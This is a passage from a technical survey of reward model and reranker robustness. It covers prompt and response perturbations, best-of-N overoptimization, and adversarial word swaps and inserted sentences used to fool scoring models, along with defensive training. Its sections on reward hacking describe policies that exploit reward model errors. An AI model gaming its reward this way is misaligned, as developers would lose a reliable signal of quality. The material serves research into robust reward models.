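*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered RewardBench's prompts and responses in 28 ways that shouldn't change which response is better. The changes included paraphrases, typos, spaces around punctuation and renamed variables in code. All ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy, whether they output a score or named the better response. Some fell below 50% on the more adversarial changes. The scoring model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

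RewardBench's math pairs are flawed because the correct response always puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. A model can therefore score well on these pairs without checking any math. This might explain why explicit and implicit reward models differed so much on RewardBench's math pairs but tied on another math test.

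Some of the 28 changes are more realistic than others. Few users surround a prompt with ten quotation marks, but many make typos, and a policy constantly produces new phrasings. Paraphrasing is the most relevant change for policy training, and it did less damage than most. A reward model that Wu and colleagues trained lost about 5 points on paraphrased chat and reasoning pairs, compared with 16 to 22 points on average for the other changes.

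### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

A reward model's input can contain a new kind of prompt, a new kind of response or both. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested these cases separately by translating English prompts and summaries into French, Spanish and German. They used a small reward model trained on English summaries.

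| Prompt | Response | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, while unfamiliar prompts lowered it by only 2. Unfamiliar responses also made the model's win probabilities less reliable. However, translation might have blurred some real differences between summaries, which would lower any judge's accuracy.

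Even when LeVine and colleagues replaced every word of the prompt at random, accuracy fell less than they expected. A less reassuring explanation for the small effect of prompts is that the model may have judged summaries mostly by how well they were written, without checking them against the original text. Scoring responses with the prompt removed would be an easy way to test this and would provide another simple baseline.

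They also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the scores r₁ and r₂ of the two responses, using

−log( exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) )

This value is higher when both scores are low. It was higher for translated responses than for English ones 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But it also depends on the overall level of the scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined for each prompt.

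This result covers one small model from 2023 and one kind of shift, but it is consistent with the results from policy training, where a mismatch between the reward model and the policy did the most harm.

### Testing a reward model the way search engines are tested

BEIR made it normal for search researchers to report results on many datasets. For reward models, the worst domain may matter more than the average, because a policy can exploit any weakness during training. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's lowest scores across types of prompt predicted the resulting policy's performance better than its average did. Averages can also hide large weaknesses, as with QRM-Gemma, a 27-billion-parameter model whose RewardBench 2 scores were 95.8% for safety and 37.2% for precise instruction following.

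Each domain also needs enough test prompts. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 100 cases from each of five RewardBench 2 domains to develop instructions for language model judges, and tests the judges on the rest. That leaves 60 test cases for precise instruction following. At 50% accuracy, the standard error on 60 cases is 6.5 points, so a 5-point improvement would be weak evidence of a real gain. The test cases are also not out-of-domain for those judges, since the development cases came from the same source.

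The candidate responses should come from the policy that the reward model will score. RewardBench 2 uses responses from 20 language models, which suits a public benchmark but can't represent any one developer's policy. Developers can easily copy PPE's method by sampling 32 responses per prompt from the policy, on problems with checkable answers, and seeing which one the reward model picks. They also need some judgments of ordinary chat, because a reward model can be good at recognizing correct answers and poor at predicting what people like.

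Finally, the measure should emphasize the top of the ranking, as nDCG does, since best-of-N uses only the top response. Measures that average over many responses can be especially misleading. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model ranked the 20 chatbots in PPE almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, because its errors on single responses mostly canceled out in each chatbot's average. Yet it was the least accurate of the trained reward models on individual pairs, and the policy trained with it was among the worst.

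### Training for unfamiliar data

Wu and colleagues tried to make a reward model less sensitive to wording by training it on paraphrases. For each response y with a human rating s, a language model wrote a paraphrase ỹ. The loss was

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term is ordinary regression, and the second penalizes any difference between the scores of the response and its paraphrase. With α set to 10, if the rating is 3 and the model scores the original 3.2 and the paraphrase 2.2, the loss is 0.04 + 10 = 10.04. Scores of 2.6 and 2.5 give a loss of 0.26, although the original's score is further from the rating. The table shows accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs and on the altered ones, averaged over all the changes.

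| Category | Standard, original | Standard, altered | Regularized, original | Regularized, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

With regularization, accuracy on the altered pairs rose by 3 to 4 points in three categories and fell by 2 in safety. The training data had no examples specifically about safety. Accuracy on the altered pairs is a better measure than the drop in accuracy from original to altered pairs, which the researchers emphasize. On hard chat, that drop shrank from 16.6 points to 8.7, but more than half of the improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs.

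The method trained the model only on paraphrases, and the results on them were uneven. The accuracy drop shrank from 11.8 to 3.9 points on safety pairs and from 5.0 to 1.4 on chat, but it barely changed on hard chat and grew from 4.9 to 5.5 on reasoning. For changes the model wasn't trained on, such as typos and distracting text, the average drop shrank by 3 to 8 points in every category. The penalty may make the model less sensitive to small details in general, which would also explain its lower accuracy on the original pairs.

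The regularized model was also more useful in practice. When each reward model chose among 64 responses, or chose the responses for fine-tuning a policy, a language model judge preferred the regularized model's results in up to 59% of comparisons. The judge was the same Llama model that wrote the paraphrases, so people might see a smaller difference.

Another approach tries to preserve what the language model learned before preference training. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) adds a text-generation loss to keep the network's internal vectors useful for writing text as well as scoring it. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, this improved accuracy on held-out preference data and on two out-of-domain benchmarks, with either 40,000 or 400,000 training pairs. Keeping the network's original weights and training only the scoring layer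 gave the worst results, so preserving what the model learned earlier isn't enough by itself.

Adding a text loss may not help every model. In the GRAM experiments, it helped the larger explicit reward model but hurt the smaller one.

A third option is to train an ensemble of reward models and combine their scores, so that errors made by only one of them count for less. In the Gemma tests, ensembles did not beat the single model with the text loss, especially with the smaller training set, even though they took several times as much compute to train. Averaging can't correct a preference for boxed answers that every model learned from the same data.

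## Why can scoring more candidates make the choice worse?

Scoring more candidates raises the chance of finding a good one, but also the chance that the scorer makes a large mistake. If a scorer gives a few bad candidates very high scores, a big enough pool will almost always contain one of them, and it will be ranked first. Rerankers have this problem when they score thousands of documents, and reward models have it in best-of-N sampling. Developers can reduce the problem by selecting less greedily or by distrusting high scores for unusual responses.

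### Reranking 5,000 documents

Search engines usually rerank only the top 100 or 1,000 documents, mainly to save computation. *Drowning in Documents* (Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reranking more would help. It used five rerankers, three first-stage retrievers and eight datasets, five from academic benchmarks and three from businesses. Each dataset had at most about 10,000 documents, so it was practical to rerank half or more of the collection.

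The table gives average recall@10, the share of a query's relevant documents that end up in the top ten, for the business datasets. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, a bi-encoder, retrieved the documents to rerank. Reranking only ten documents can't change which ten they are, so the first column is the retriever's own recall. One reranker is missing because of legal restrictions on the business data.

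| Reranker | 10 documents | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage rerank-1 | 0.825 | 0.845 | 0.810 | 0.770 |
| Voyage rerank-lite-1 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.773 | 0.718 |
| Cohere rerank v3 | 0.825 | 0.816 | 0.786 | 0.784 |
| BGE reranker v2 | 0.825 | 0.787 | 0.752 | 0.741 |
| A perfect reranker | 0.825 | 0.970 | 0.994 | 1.000 |

Only one of the four rerankers improved on the retriever at 100 documents, and all four did worse than the retriever at 1,000, even though the best possible result kept rising because longer lists contained more of the relevant documents.

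The academic datasets had a similar pattern. In one extreme case, on a set of biology questions, BGE's recall fell from 0.524 to 0.041 at 100 documents and 0.009 at 5,000.

How much a reranker helps depends on the retriever it is compared with. The next table shows how many of the 37 combinations of reranker and dataset had any increase in recall@10 after reranking.

| First-stage retriever | Better with 100 documents | Better with 5,000 documents |
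|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 28 | 22 |
| voyage-2 | 21 | 10 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 12 | 3 |

When BM25 retrieved the documents, reranking more of them kept improving results on the business datasets. Voyage rerank-1's score rose from 0.699 with 100 documents to 0.796 with 5,000. But text-embedding-3-large scored 0.825 on those datasets without any reranker.

These figures are from November 2024, and Jacob and colleagues revised the paper in July 2025. Newer rerankers may hold up better. The companies behind three of the five rerankers don't publish their designs or training data, so we can't tell from these results which design choice causes the problem.

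### A dishwasher in the top five

Jacob and colleagues looked for the cause in queries where recall fell as the number of reranked documents rose from 100 to 5,000. One query was a claim about acetylation, a chemical change to proteins. The retriever ranked a relevant review article second, but Voyage rerank-1 moved it to 40th. The document the reranker placed fifth, which the retriever had ranked 4,859th, combines the title of a cancer paper with a patent for a sink and dishwasher.

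Cohere's reranker ranked the same document fourth for a claim about blood chemistry in children. The document seems to be a corrupted record that two companies' rerankers score too highly. The researchers picked these examples because they were surprising, so they don't show how common such errors are.

Jacob and colleagues suggest that rerankers are trained on too few irrelevant documents. For one pair of models, the developers trained the bi-encoder with 16,384 random negatives at a time and the reranker with only four, because the reranker is a cross-encoder, which takes much more computation to train. Rerankers also tend to be trained on documents that a retriever has already selected. A person can easily tell that a dishwasher patent is irrelevant, but the reranker's training data may not have included any negatives like it.

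This would also explain why short lists are safer. For a bad document to be chosen from a list of 100, both the retriever and the reranker have to score it too highly, whereas in a list of 5,000 a mistake by the reranker is mostly enough.

A reranker's tendency to accept irrelevant documents also does more harm in a longer list. Suppose a reranker scores 1% of irrelevant documents above the relevant one. About one irrelevant document outranks it in a list of 100, while about ten do in a list of 1,000, which is enough to push the relevant document out of the top ten. *The Overthinking Predicament* reports that written reasoning makes rerankers accept more irrelevant documents when they judge each one separately, which does the most harm when most of the list is irrelevant.

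Reading documents together seemed to help. Jacob and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rank up to 1,000 documents in overlapping windows of 20. It was more accurate than the other rerankers, and its accuracy held up better as the number of documents grew. A document in last place has to finish in the upper half of 99 consecutive windows to reach the top ten. At 1,000 documents, the model's output was unusable in about 10% of windows, mostly when nothing in the window was relevant. The researchers kept the retriever's order in those windows, which may have stopped some irrelevant documents from rising.

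But rerankers that read lists have limits too. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) describes one whose benefit leveled off, and may have declined, beyond 30 documents on one dataset and 40 on another. The suspected cause is the length of the input.

### One junk response in a thousand

Best-of-N has the same weakness. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is junk with a quality of 0, but the reward model gives it the highest possible score. The other responses have qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model ranks them perfectly. Best-of-N returns junk whenever the N responses include any, which has a probability of

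1 − 0.999^N

| N | Chance of returning junk | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

At first, a larger N helps mainly by finding better ordinary responses. Once the best of them is close to 1, further gains are small, but the chance of junk keeps growing. Quality peaks at around 31 responses. At 1,000, the system does worse than it would by returning a single response without a reward model.

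Pairwise accuracy, the usual test, would miss this problem. Junk appears in only 0.2% of random pairs, so this reward model has a pairwise accuracy of 99.8%. Its average calibration error could also be very low because junk is so rare.

A better test is to check the responses with the highest scores. Out of 10,000 responses, about ten would be junk, and those would have the highest scores of all. About half of the 20 highest-scoring responses would therefore be junk, while a developer who read 20 random responses would have only a 2% chance of seeing any.

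### When errors don't cause a fall

Best-of-N almost always picks a response whose score is too high, because overrated responses are more likely to get the top score. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. But the chosen response can still get better as N grows.

Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, true quality then makes up half of any high score. The highest-scoring of 10 responses has an average score of 2.2 and an average quality of 1.1. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, these averages rise to 4.6 and 2.3. Sampling more responses therefore makes the reward model overrate the winner by more, but the winner's average quality still rises.

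Scoring more candidates can make the choice worse if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. If one error in 1,000 is above 10 points, almost every score above 10 comes from a large error, because true quality exceeds 5 points only about once in 3.5 million responses. As N grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the response with the largest error, and its average quality falls back toward 0, the average for all responses.

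It wouldn't fall below 0, because these errors are unrelated to quality. Best-of-N does worse than a random response, as in the junk example, only if the reward model overrates bad responses in particular.

Light-tailed errors can also make the choice worse if they are larger for bad responses. Suppose half of all answers are correct. Scores for correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while scores for wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Correct answers then make up 63% of those scoring above 2, but only 26% of those scoring above 4. A developer therefore needs to know which responses get extreme scores, as well as how common such scores are.

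### The rise and fall in real reward models

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this pattern in 2022 with a method that later researchers have copied. They used one reward model in place of human judges and trained weaker reward models on its preferences. Because the first model can easily score every response, researchers can see when a weaker model's choices stop improving.

Math problems allow a more direct test because their answers are known. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to 512 responses to each problem and used a small reward model, OASST, to choose among them. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 responses. On BigBench-Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

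A better reward model can choose among far more candidates before its choices get worse. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) used four reward models to choose among 8,192 responses from the language model Phi-3-Mini. On GSM8K, choosing with OASST lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single response, while ArmoRM, which has about five times as many parameters, raised it by 13.1%.

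OASST's result means that it must have overrated wrong answers more than right ones among the highest-scoring responses, and that its errors weren't just random noise added to quality.

### Choosing how strictly to select

If quality peaks at some N, a developer can try to find that N and stop there. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this hedging. Their method needs one batch of responses that have both reward model scores and trustworthy quality judgments, perhaps from a larger and more expensive model. Let u be a response's rank by score, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and q(u) the average quality at that rank. The average quality of best-of-N is then

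∫ q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

With N at 10, a response at the 99th percentile gets a weight of 9.1, and one at the median gets 0.02. A developer can therefore calculate the result for any N from the same batch, without running best-of-N again. The algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the N at which the curve stops rising.

Khalaf and colleagues also apply it to two softer ways of choosing:

- **Soft best-of-N** picks each response with a probability proportional to exp(λ · score). If three responses score 3, 2 and 1 and λ is 2, their chances are 87%, 12% and 2%. With λ at 0, the choice is random, and with a very large λ, it is ordinary best-of-N.
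- **Best-of-Poisson** draws N at random for each prompt, as 1 plus a number from a Poisson distribution. This closely imitates the best possible policy under a KL penalty, without any training. For the same average score, its KL divergence from the original policy is at most 0.007 higher.

In one simulation, the reward model was perfect except for the top 5% of its scores, where a higher score meant lower quality. With 50 or more responses, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ had about 10% higher average quality than ordinary best-of-N. A second experiment used small reward models trained on preferences from a larger one, sometimes with 25% of the labels reversed. Hedging found the peak in quality when there was one. When higher scores meant lower quality across a reward model's whole range, the best λ was 0, which means ignoring the reward model.

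Under their main theorem, titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", quality can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Despite its title, the theorem doesn't show that quality must eventually fall.

Even that is too strong as stated, because the theorem covers any bounded measure of quality. Suppose the top 0.1% of responses by score are correct, the next 0.9% are wrong, the next 9% are correct, and the rest are wrong. Accuracy rises to 73% at N = 25, falls to 30% at about 250, and climbs back to 63% at 1,000. The theorem needs the added assumption that quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. A developer should therefore plot the whole curve of accuracy against N instead of stopping at the first peak.

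Using the same N for every prompt is also a compromise, because the best value depends on the prompt. Huang and colleagues point out that developers may have no way of knowing the best N for each prompt.

### Coverage and pessimism

Huang and colleagues ask how good the chosen response can possibly be, given the reward model's errors. Their answer depends on coverage, or how often the original policy already writes the kind of response the developer wants. They measure it with

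C = the average of π*(y) / π_ref(y), over responses y from π*

where π* is an ideal policy and π_ref the original one. If 10% of the original policy's responses are correct and the ideal policy writes only those, each becomes ten times as probable, and C is 10. A higher C means worse coverage.

Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the original policy's responses. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the ideal policy by at most

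C / N + √(N · ε²)

The first term shrinks as N grows, because the sample is more likely to include a good response. The second term grows because best-of-N can make any response up to N times as probable, including those with the largest errors. In the junk example, ε² is about 0.001, so the second term is 0.1 for N = 10 and 1 for N = 1,000. The actual chances of returning junk were 1% and 63%, both within these limits.

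No method can guarantee a shortfall much smaller than √(C · ε²). Best-of-N can't always match that, even with the best N. For a fixed C, its guaranteed shortfall shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3) instead of ε. If ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times larger, ignoring constant factors. But when every answer is either right or wrong, best-of-N with a well-chosen N does about as well as any method can.

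Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, gives each response a weight of

max(0, (score − λ) / β)

and picks responses in proportion to their weights. The developer chooses β, and the algorithm sets λ so that the weights average 1. Suppose four responses score 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. With β at 0.4, λ is 0.2 and the chances are 50%, 37.5%, 12.5% and 0%. With β at 0.05, λ is 0.8 and the top response always wins.

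The weight of a junk response stops growing once the sample is large enough, unlike in best-of-N. In the junk example with β at 0.01, a junk response's weight is about 14, so the method returns junk 1.4% of the time whether there are 1,000 responses or a million. The average quality is 0.94, the same as best-of-N at its peak.

On GSM8K with OASST, pessimism turned the 5.6% loss into a gain of 0.9%. With the two largest reward models, pessimism did about as well as best-of-N. However, the researchers chose the best β for pessimism but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N, so part of the advantage comes from tuning.

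### Is best-of-N good enough after all?

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) partly answers the pessimism study, which Adam Block also worked on. The 2026 paper notes that in the earlier experiments, a well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than pessimism or needed fewer samples.

Sriraman and Block also argue that the earlier theory measured the wrong things. Developers rarely know a response's true numerical quality, but they can find out how often people prefer it to another response. Sriraman and Block therefore judge a method by its win rate and a reward model by how often it puts two random responses in the wrong order. They prove that, by these measures, best-of-N is optimal if N is well chosen, and the earlier pessimism method can be arbitrarily worse.

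This makes sense because pessimism, unlike best-of-N, uses the gaps between scores, so it can go wrong when those gaps are unreliable. In the four-response example, raising the top score from 1.0 to 3.0 keeps the order the same but, with β still at 0.4, raises that response's chance of being chosen from 50% to 100%.

The two studies are compatible because they make different assumptions and have different goals. Sriraman and Block also agree that best-of-N fails when N is too large. Their remedy penalizes a selection method for making responses more than M times as probable as they were under the original policy, where M is a chosen limit. They prove this version is also optimal for win rate and doesn't get worse as N grows.

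### Penalizing unusual responses

Hedging and pessimism treat two responses with the same score alike, even if one is ordinary and the other bizarre. Yu and colleagues try to tell them apart. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal vector for a response, using only typical responses from the policy. When the prediction is poor, the response is probably unlike those the reward model can judge reliably. Their method, called caution, lowers the score accordingly:

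adjusted score = score − λ · (prediction error)

Suppose a strange response scores 3 with a prediction error of 2.5, and an ordinary one scores 2 with an error of 0.5. With λ at 1, the adjusted scores are 0.5 and 1.5, so the ordinary response ranks higher.

The table shows accuracy at the best N and at N = 512. In the second row, the system picks the response with the smallest prediction error, without using the reward model's score. The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K problems, so the other two datasets were outside its training data.

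| Chosen by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Prediction error only | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

Caution prevented most of the fall on GSM8K and some of it elsewhere. But on both unfamiliar datasets, the system did best when it ignored the OASST reward model's scores entirely. Those scores evidently did more harm than good, so we can learn little from these results about how much caution would help a strong reward model.

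What the network learns to predict also matters. GSM8K accuracy at 512 responses was 81.0% when it predicted the reward model's own vectors, but at most 74.9% when it predicted the output of a random network, a common way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

The method can reject an excellent response because it is unusual. Picking the most typical answer may work well for math problems, where correct solutions often look alike, but it could penalize originality in creative writing.

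### Where rerankers and reward models differ

A search engine's candidates get worse further down the list. In the business datasets, the top 100 documents already allowed a recall of up to 0.970, so the next 4,900 could add only 0.030 and mostly gave the reranker more chances to make a mistake. Best-of-N candidates have no such order. They all come from the same policy, so the thousandth response has the same chance of being excellent or bad as the first.

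Search engines can therefore use the retriever's ranking to identify doubtful candidates, and either leave them out or combine the two models' scores. In best-of-N, a developer needs another sign that a response is doubtful, such as caution's prediction error.

On the other hand, a single mistake does more harm in best-of-N, because the user sees only one response. A junk document on a results page takes one of ten places, and the user can skip it.

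Policy training is even riskier, because it changes how often the policy produces junk. Suppose junk scores 1, every other response scores 0, and the weight β of the KL penalty is 0.1. The best policy under that penalty makes junk exp(1 / 0.1), or about 22,000, times as probable relative to the other responses. If the original policy produced junk once in 1,000 responses, the trained policy would produce it 96% of the time, while best-of-16 would return it 1.6% of the time.

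In this example, a stronger penalty, with β at 1, would reduce junk to 0.3% of the responses. But that works because junk scores just one point higher than the rest. Khalaf and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who found that a KL penalty doesn't prevent overoptimization when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A reward model that passes a best-of-16 test may therefore still be unsafe for training a policy.

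## Do the same manipulations fool rerankers and reward models?

Most manipulations that fool rerankers also fool reward models. Typos and word swaps can make either kind of model score a bad text above a good one, and training against such edits makes both harder to fool. Inserting irrelevant text is an exception, because it often raises a reranker's score but rarely a reward model's. A defense can also protect one kind of model against new manipulations but not the other, so developers should retest defenses from search before relying on them in a reward model.

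### A shared definition of failure

Researchers who attack chatbots have to decide which outputs count as harmful. Tamber and colleagues avoid this by studying models that score text, where a failure is simply a scoring error. They count two kinds:

- An altered irrelevant passage ranks first, or an altered rejected response outscores the chosen one.
- An unrelated sentence, inserted into a relevant passage or a chosen response, raises its score.

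They tested one model of each type, all trained with the softmax loss.

| | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | E5 (BERT-base) | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
| Training data | MS MARCO and three other sets from RLHN | The same | HelpSteer3 and Skywork pairs |
| Texts per training example | 1 relevant, 7 irrelevant | 1 relevant, 7 irrelevant | 1 chosen, 1 rejected |
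| Attack test | TREC queries | TREC queries | 100 prompts from RewardBench 2 |

There were three kinds of edits. The first was typos and scrambled words. The second was "guided" swaps, which use the model's gradients to choose replacement words and so require access to its weights. The third was "plausible" swaps, which use words that are likely in that position according to another language model. A search ran for up to 512 steps and kept the edits that raised the score most. The table shows how often each manipulation succeeded before any defensive training.

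| Manipulation | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and scrambled words | 99.7% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Guided swaps | 100% | 97.9% | 95.3% |
| Plausible swaps | 100% | 93.8% | 99.3% |
| Inserted sentence | 31.2% | 21.1% | 2.3% |

The first three rows don't show which type of model is most robust, because an altered passage had to beat every other candidate for the query, while an altered response only had to beat the chosen one. A plausible swap can also correct a mistake. If a rejected response gives 17 × 24 as 418 and the search changes this to 408, the response deserves its higher score. That might be one reason plausible swaps worked so well on the reward model.

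Success rates also depend on how long the search runs. With a smaller search, typos fooled the undefended retriever 72% of the time and a retriever strongly trained against typos only 9% of the time. With the full search, the rates rose to 99.7% and 78%. Tamber and colleagues therefore also count the edits needed, which separates the models better.

Inserted sentences may affect reward models less than rerankers because reward models score preference rather than relevance. A passage with an advertisement at the end still answers the query, but adding one to a response plainly makes it worse. The comparison can't confirm this explanation, because the models also differ in size and training data. Any increase in score, however small, counts as a failure here, so many of the reranker's failures may not have changed a ranking. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025), by two of the same researchers, had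 already shown that inserted text can mislead retrievers, rerankers and language models that judge relevance.

### Three ways to train against manipulation

The first defense penalizes the model when an altered text scores higher than its original. It adds this term to the usual loss:

w · max(0, s(altered) − s(original))²

where s is the score and w sets the strength of the penalty. If the original scores 1.0 and the altered version 1.4, the penalty is 0.16w. If the altered version scores 0.7, there is no penalty, since a damaged text may deserve a lower score. Tamber and colleagues trained separate models with this penalty for typos, guided swaps and inserted text.

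The second defense keeps the words the same but slightly shifts the vectors that represent them inside the network, in the direction that raises the loss and up to a fixed size. The model trains on both the clean and the shifted versions, which teaches it not to react strongly to tiny changes.

The third defense penalizes any difference between the scores of a text and its paraphrase, much like the method Wu and colleagues used. Unlike the first defense, it also penalizes a drop in score.

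Finally, the researchers combined all of these except paraphrasing, which had helped least.

Search researchers had already trained rankers against altered text. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (2023) studied the trade-off between accuracy and robustness but left defenses against unseen attacks to future work. Tamber and colleagues test such defenses by attacking each model with manipulations it hadn't trained on.

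### Which defenses carry over?

The table gives the average number of edits needed to fool each model at medium training strength, so higher is better. Failed attacks count as 512 edits.

| Defense | Reranker, typos | Reranker, guided | Reranker, plausible | Reward model, typos | Reward model, guided | Reward model, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 62 | 88 | 98 | 94 | 49 |
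| Typos | 270 | 106 | 115 | 256 | 176 | 71 |
| Guided swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 226 | 258 | 76 |
| Shifted vectors | 168 | 76 | 91 | 148 | 123 | 66 |
| Inserted text | 112 | 52 | 83 | 163 | 142 | 74 |
| Paraphrases | 114 | 55 | 88 | 128 | 118 | 61 |
| Combination | 273 | 151 | 116 | 276 | 272 | 83 |

Training against typos or guided swaps helped with all three kinds of edit in both models. Shifting the vectors usually helped too, but less.

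Only the two defenses that included inserted text did much against inserted sentences. They cut the reranker's failure rate to 0.3% or less, while every other defense left it between 20% and 23%. They also cut the reward model's failure rate from 2.3% to 0.03%. A developer who trained and tested only on word swaps would miss the weakness to inserted sentences.

Training on inserted text made the reward model considerably harder to fool with edits, but made the reranker slightly easier to fool. This was the biggest difference between the models, and Tamber and colleagues don't explain it. The training wasn't quite the same for both models, since the reranker's also included passages with the query itself inserted, which have no counterpart in the reward model's training.

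Paraphrasing gave the reward model only small, inconsistent gains. Wu and colleagues had found that it helped with other changes, but they applied a fixed set of changes instead of searching for ones that raised the score.

The combination looks best overall partly because the table compares defenses at medium strength. At high strength, training the reward model against guided swaps alone raised the three edit counts to 403, 382 and 140, well above the combination's. That model still failed on 1% of inserted sentences, so the combination gives broader protection. The researchers tested the combination against these manipulations only at medium strength, where plausible swaps still eventually fooled the reward model 97% of the time.

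### What happens to ordinary accuracy?

Making the reranker more robust did little harm to its accuracy. The combination raised its average nDCG@10 on 12 datasets from 61.5 to 62.4 (out of 100), with gains on ten of them. More than half of the total gain came from Climate-FEVER, a dataset for checking claims about climate, and Touché-2020, the argument collection on which BM25 has often beaten neural rankers. Training on altered text may have made the reranker rely less on patterns specific to its training data, but two datasets are weak evidence for this.

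The combination lowered the 3-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes from 63.3% to 62.9%. It raised the 8-billion-parameter version's average from 66.9% to 67.8%. Both changes are small, so the safest reading is that the combination had no clear effect.

### Did the policies improve?

Training a policy is a search for high scores, much like these attacks, so a reward model that resists them should also resist overoptimization. Tamber and colleagues trained three policies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different 8-billion-parameter reward model, after putting all the rewards on the same scale. One reward model was undefended, and the other two were trained with the combination at medium and high strength. Gemini 3 Flash then compared the policies' responses to 1,774 prompts from WildBench and Arena-Hard, judging each pair in both orders.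 The table shows how the policies from the defended reward models did against the one from the undefended model.

| Defense strength | KL penalty weight β | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| High | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| Medium | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| High | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |

All four advantages are statistically significant but small, at 0.07 to 0.10 points on a scale from −2 to 2. The new policies also tended to stay closer to the original policy.

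Better accuracy can't easily explain the improvement. The high-strength reward model was only 0.2 points more accurate on average than the undefended one and had a slightly higher loss on held-out preference pairs, yet the policies trained with it did about as well as those from the medium-strength model. This suggests that robustness has a benefit that ordinary accuracy tests don't measure.

However, the evidence for less reward hacking is indirect, since a smaller move away from the original policy is consistent with less hacking but doesn't prove it. The policy trained with the undefended reward model still beat the original Llama, by 55.5% to 39.2% with β at 0.01, so training hadn't reached the point where quality collapses. A longer run, with a trusted measure of quality along the way, would show whether the defended models delay that point. The attack tests used the 3-billion-parameter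 reward models, so they don't directly show how robust the larger ones were.

### Borrowing responses from other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents a defense for reward models alone. It targets features that have nothing to do with the prompt, such as length and formatting. In about 60% of the pairs in its data, the chosen response was longer than the rejected one, so a reward model could get about 60% of the pairs right by picking the longer response.

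Their remedy resembles the random negatives of search. They added responses written for other prompts and labeled the new pairs by two rules:

- A response to the prompt beats a response to a different prompt.
- Two responses to different prompts tie.

If a short tip about tomorrow's presentation beats a long, neatly formatted essay on tax law, length and formatting no longer predict the winner. Most such pairs are too easy to improve the model much, so the researchers kept only those on which the original reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Adding them increased the training set from 700,000 examples to 2.4 million.

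The new reward model, which reads two responses together, raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose by 14 points on hard chat but fell by 4 on reasoning. The researchers suggest that irrelevant features matter less in math and code.

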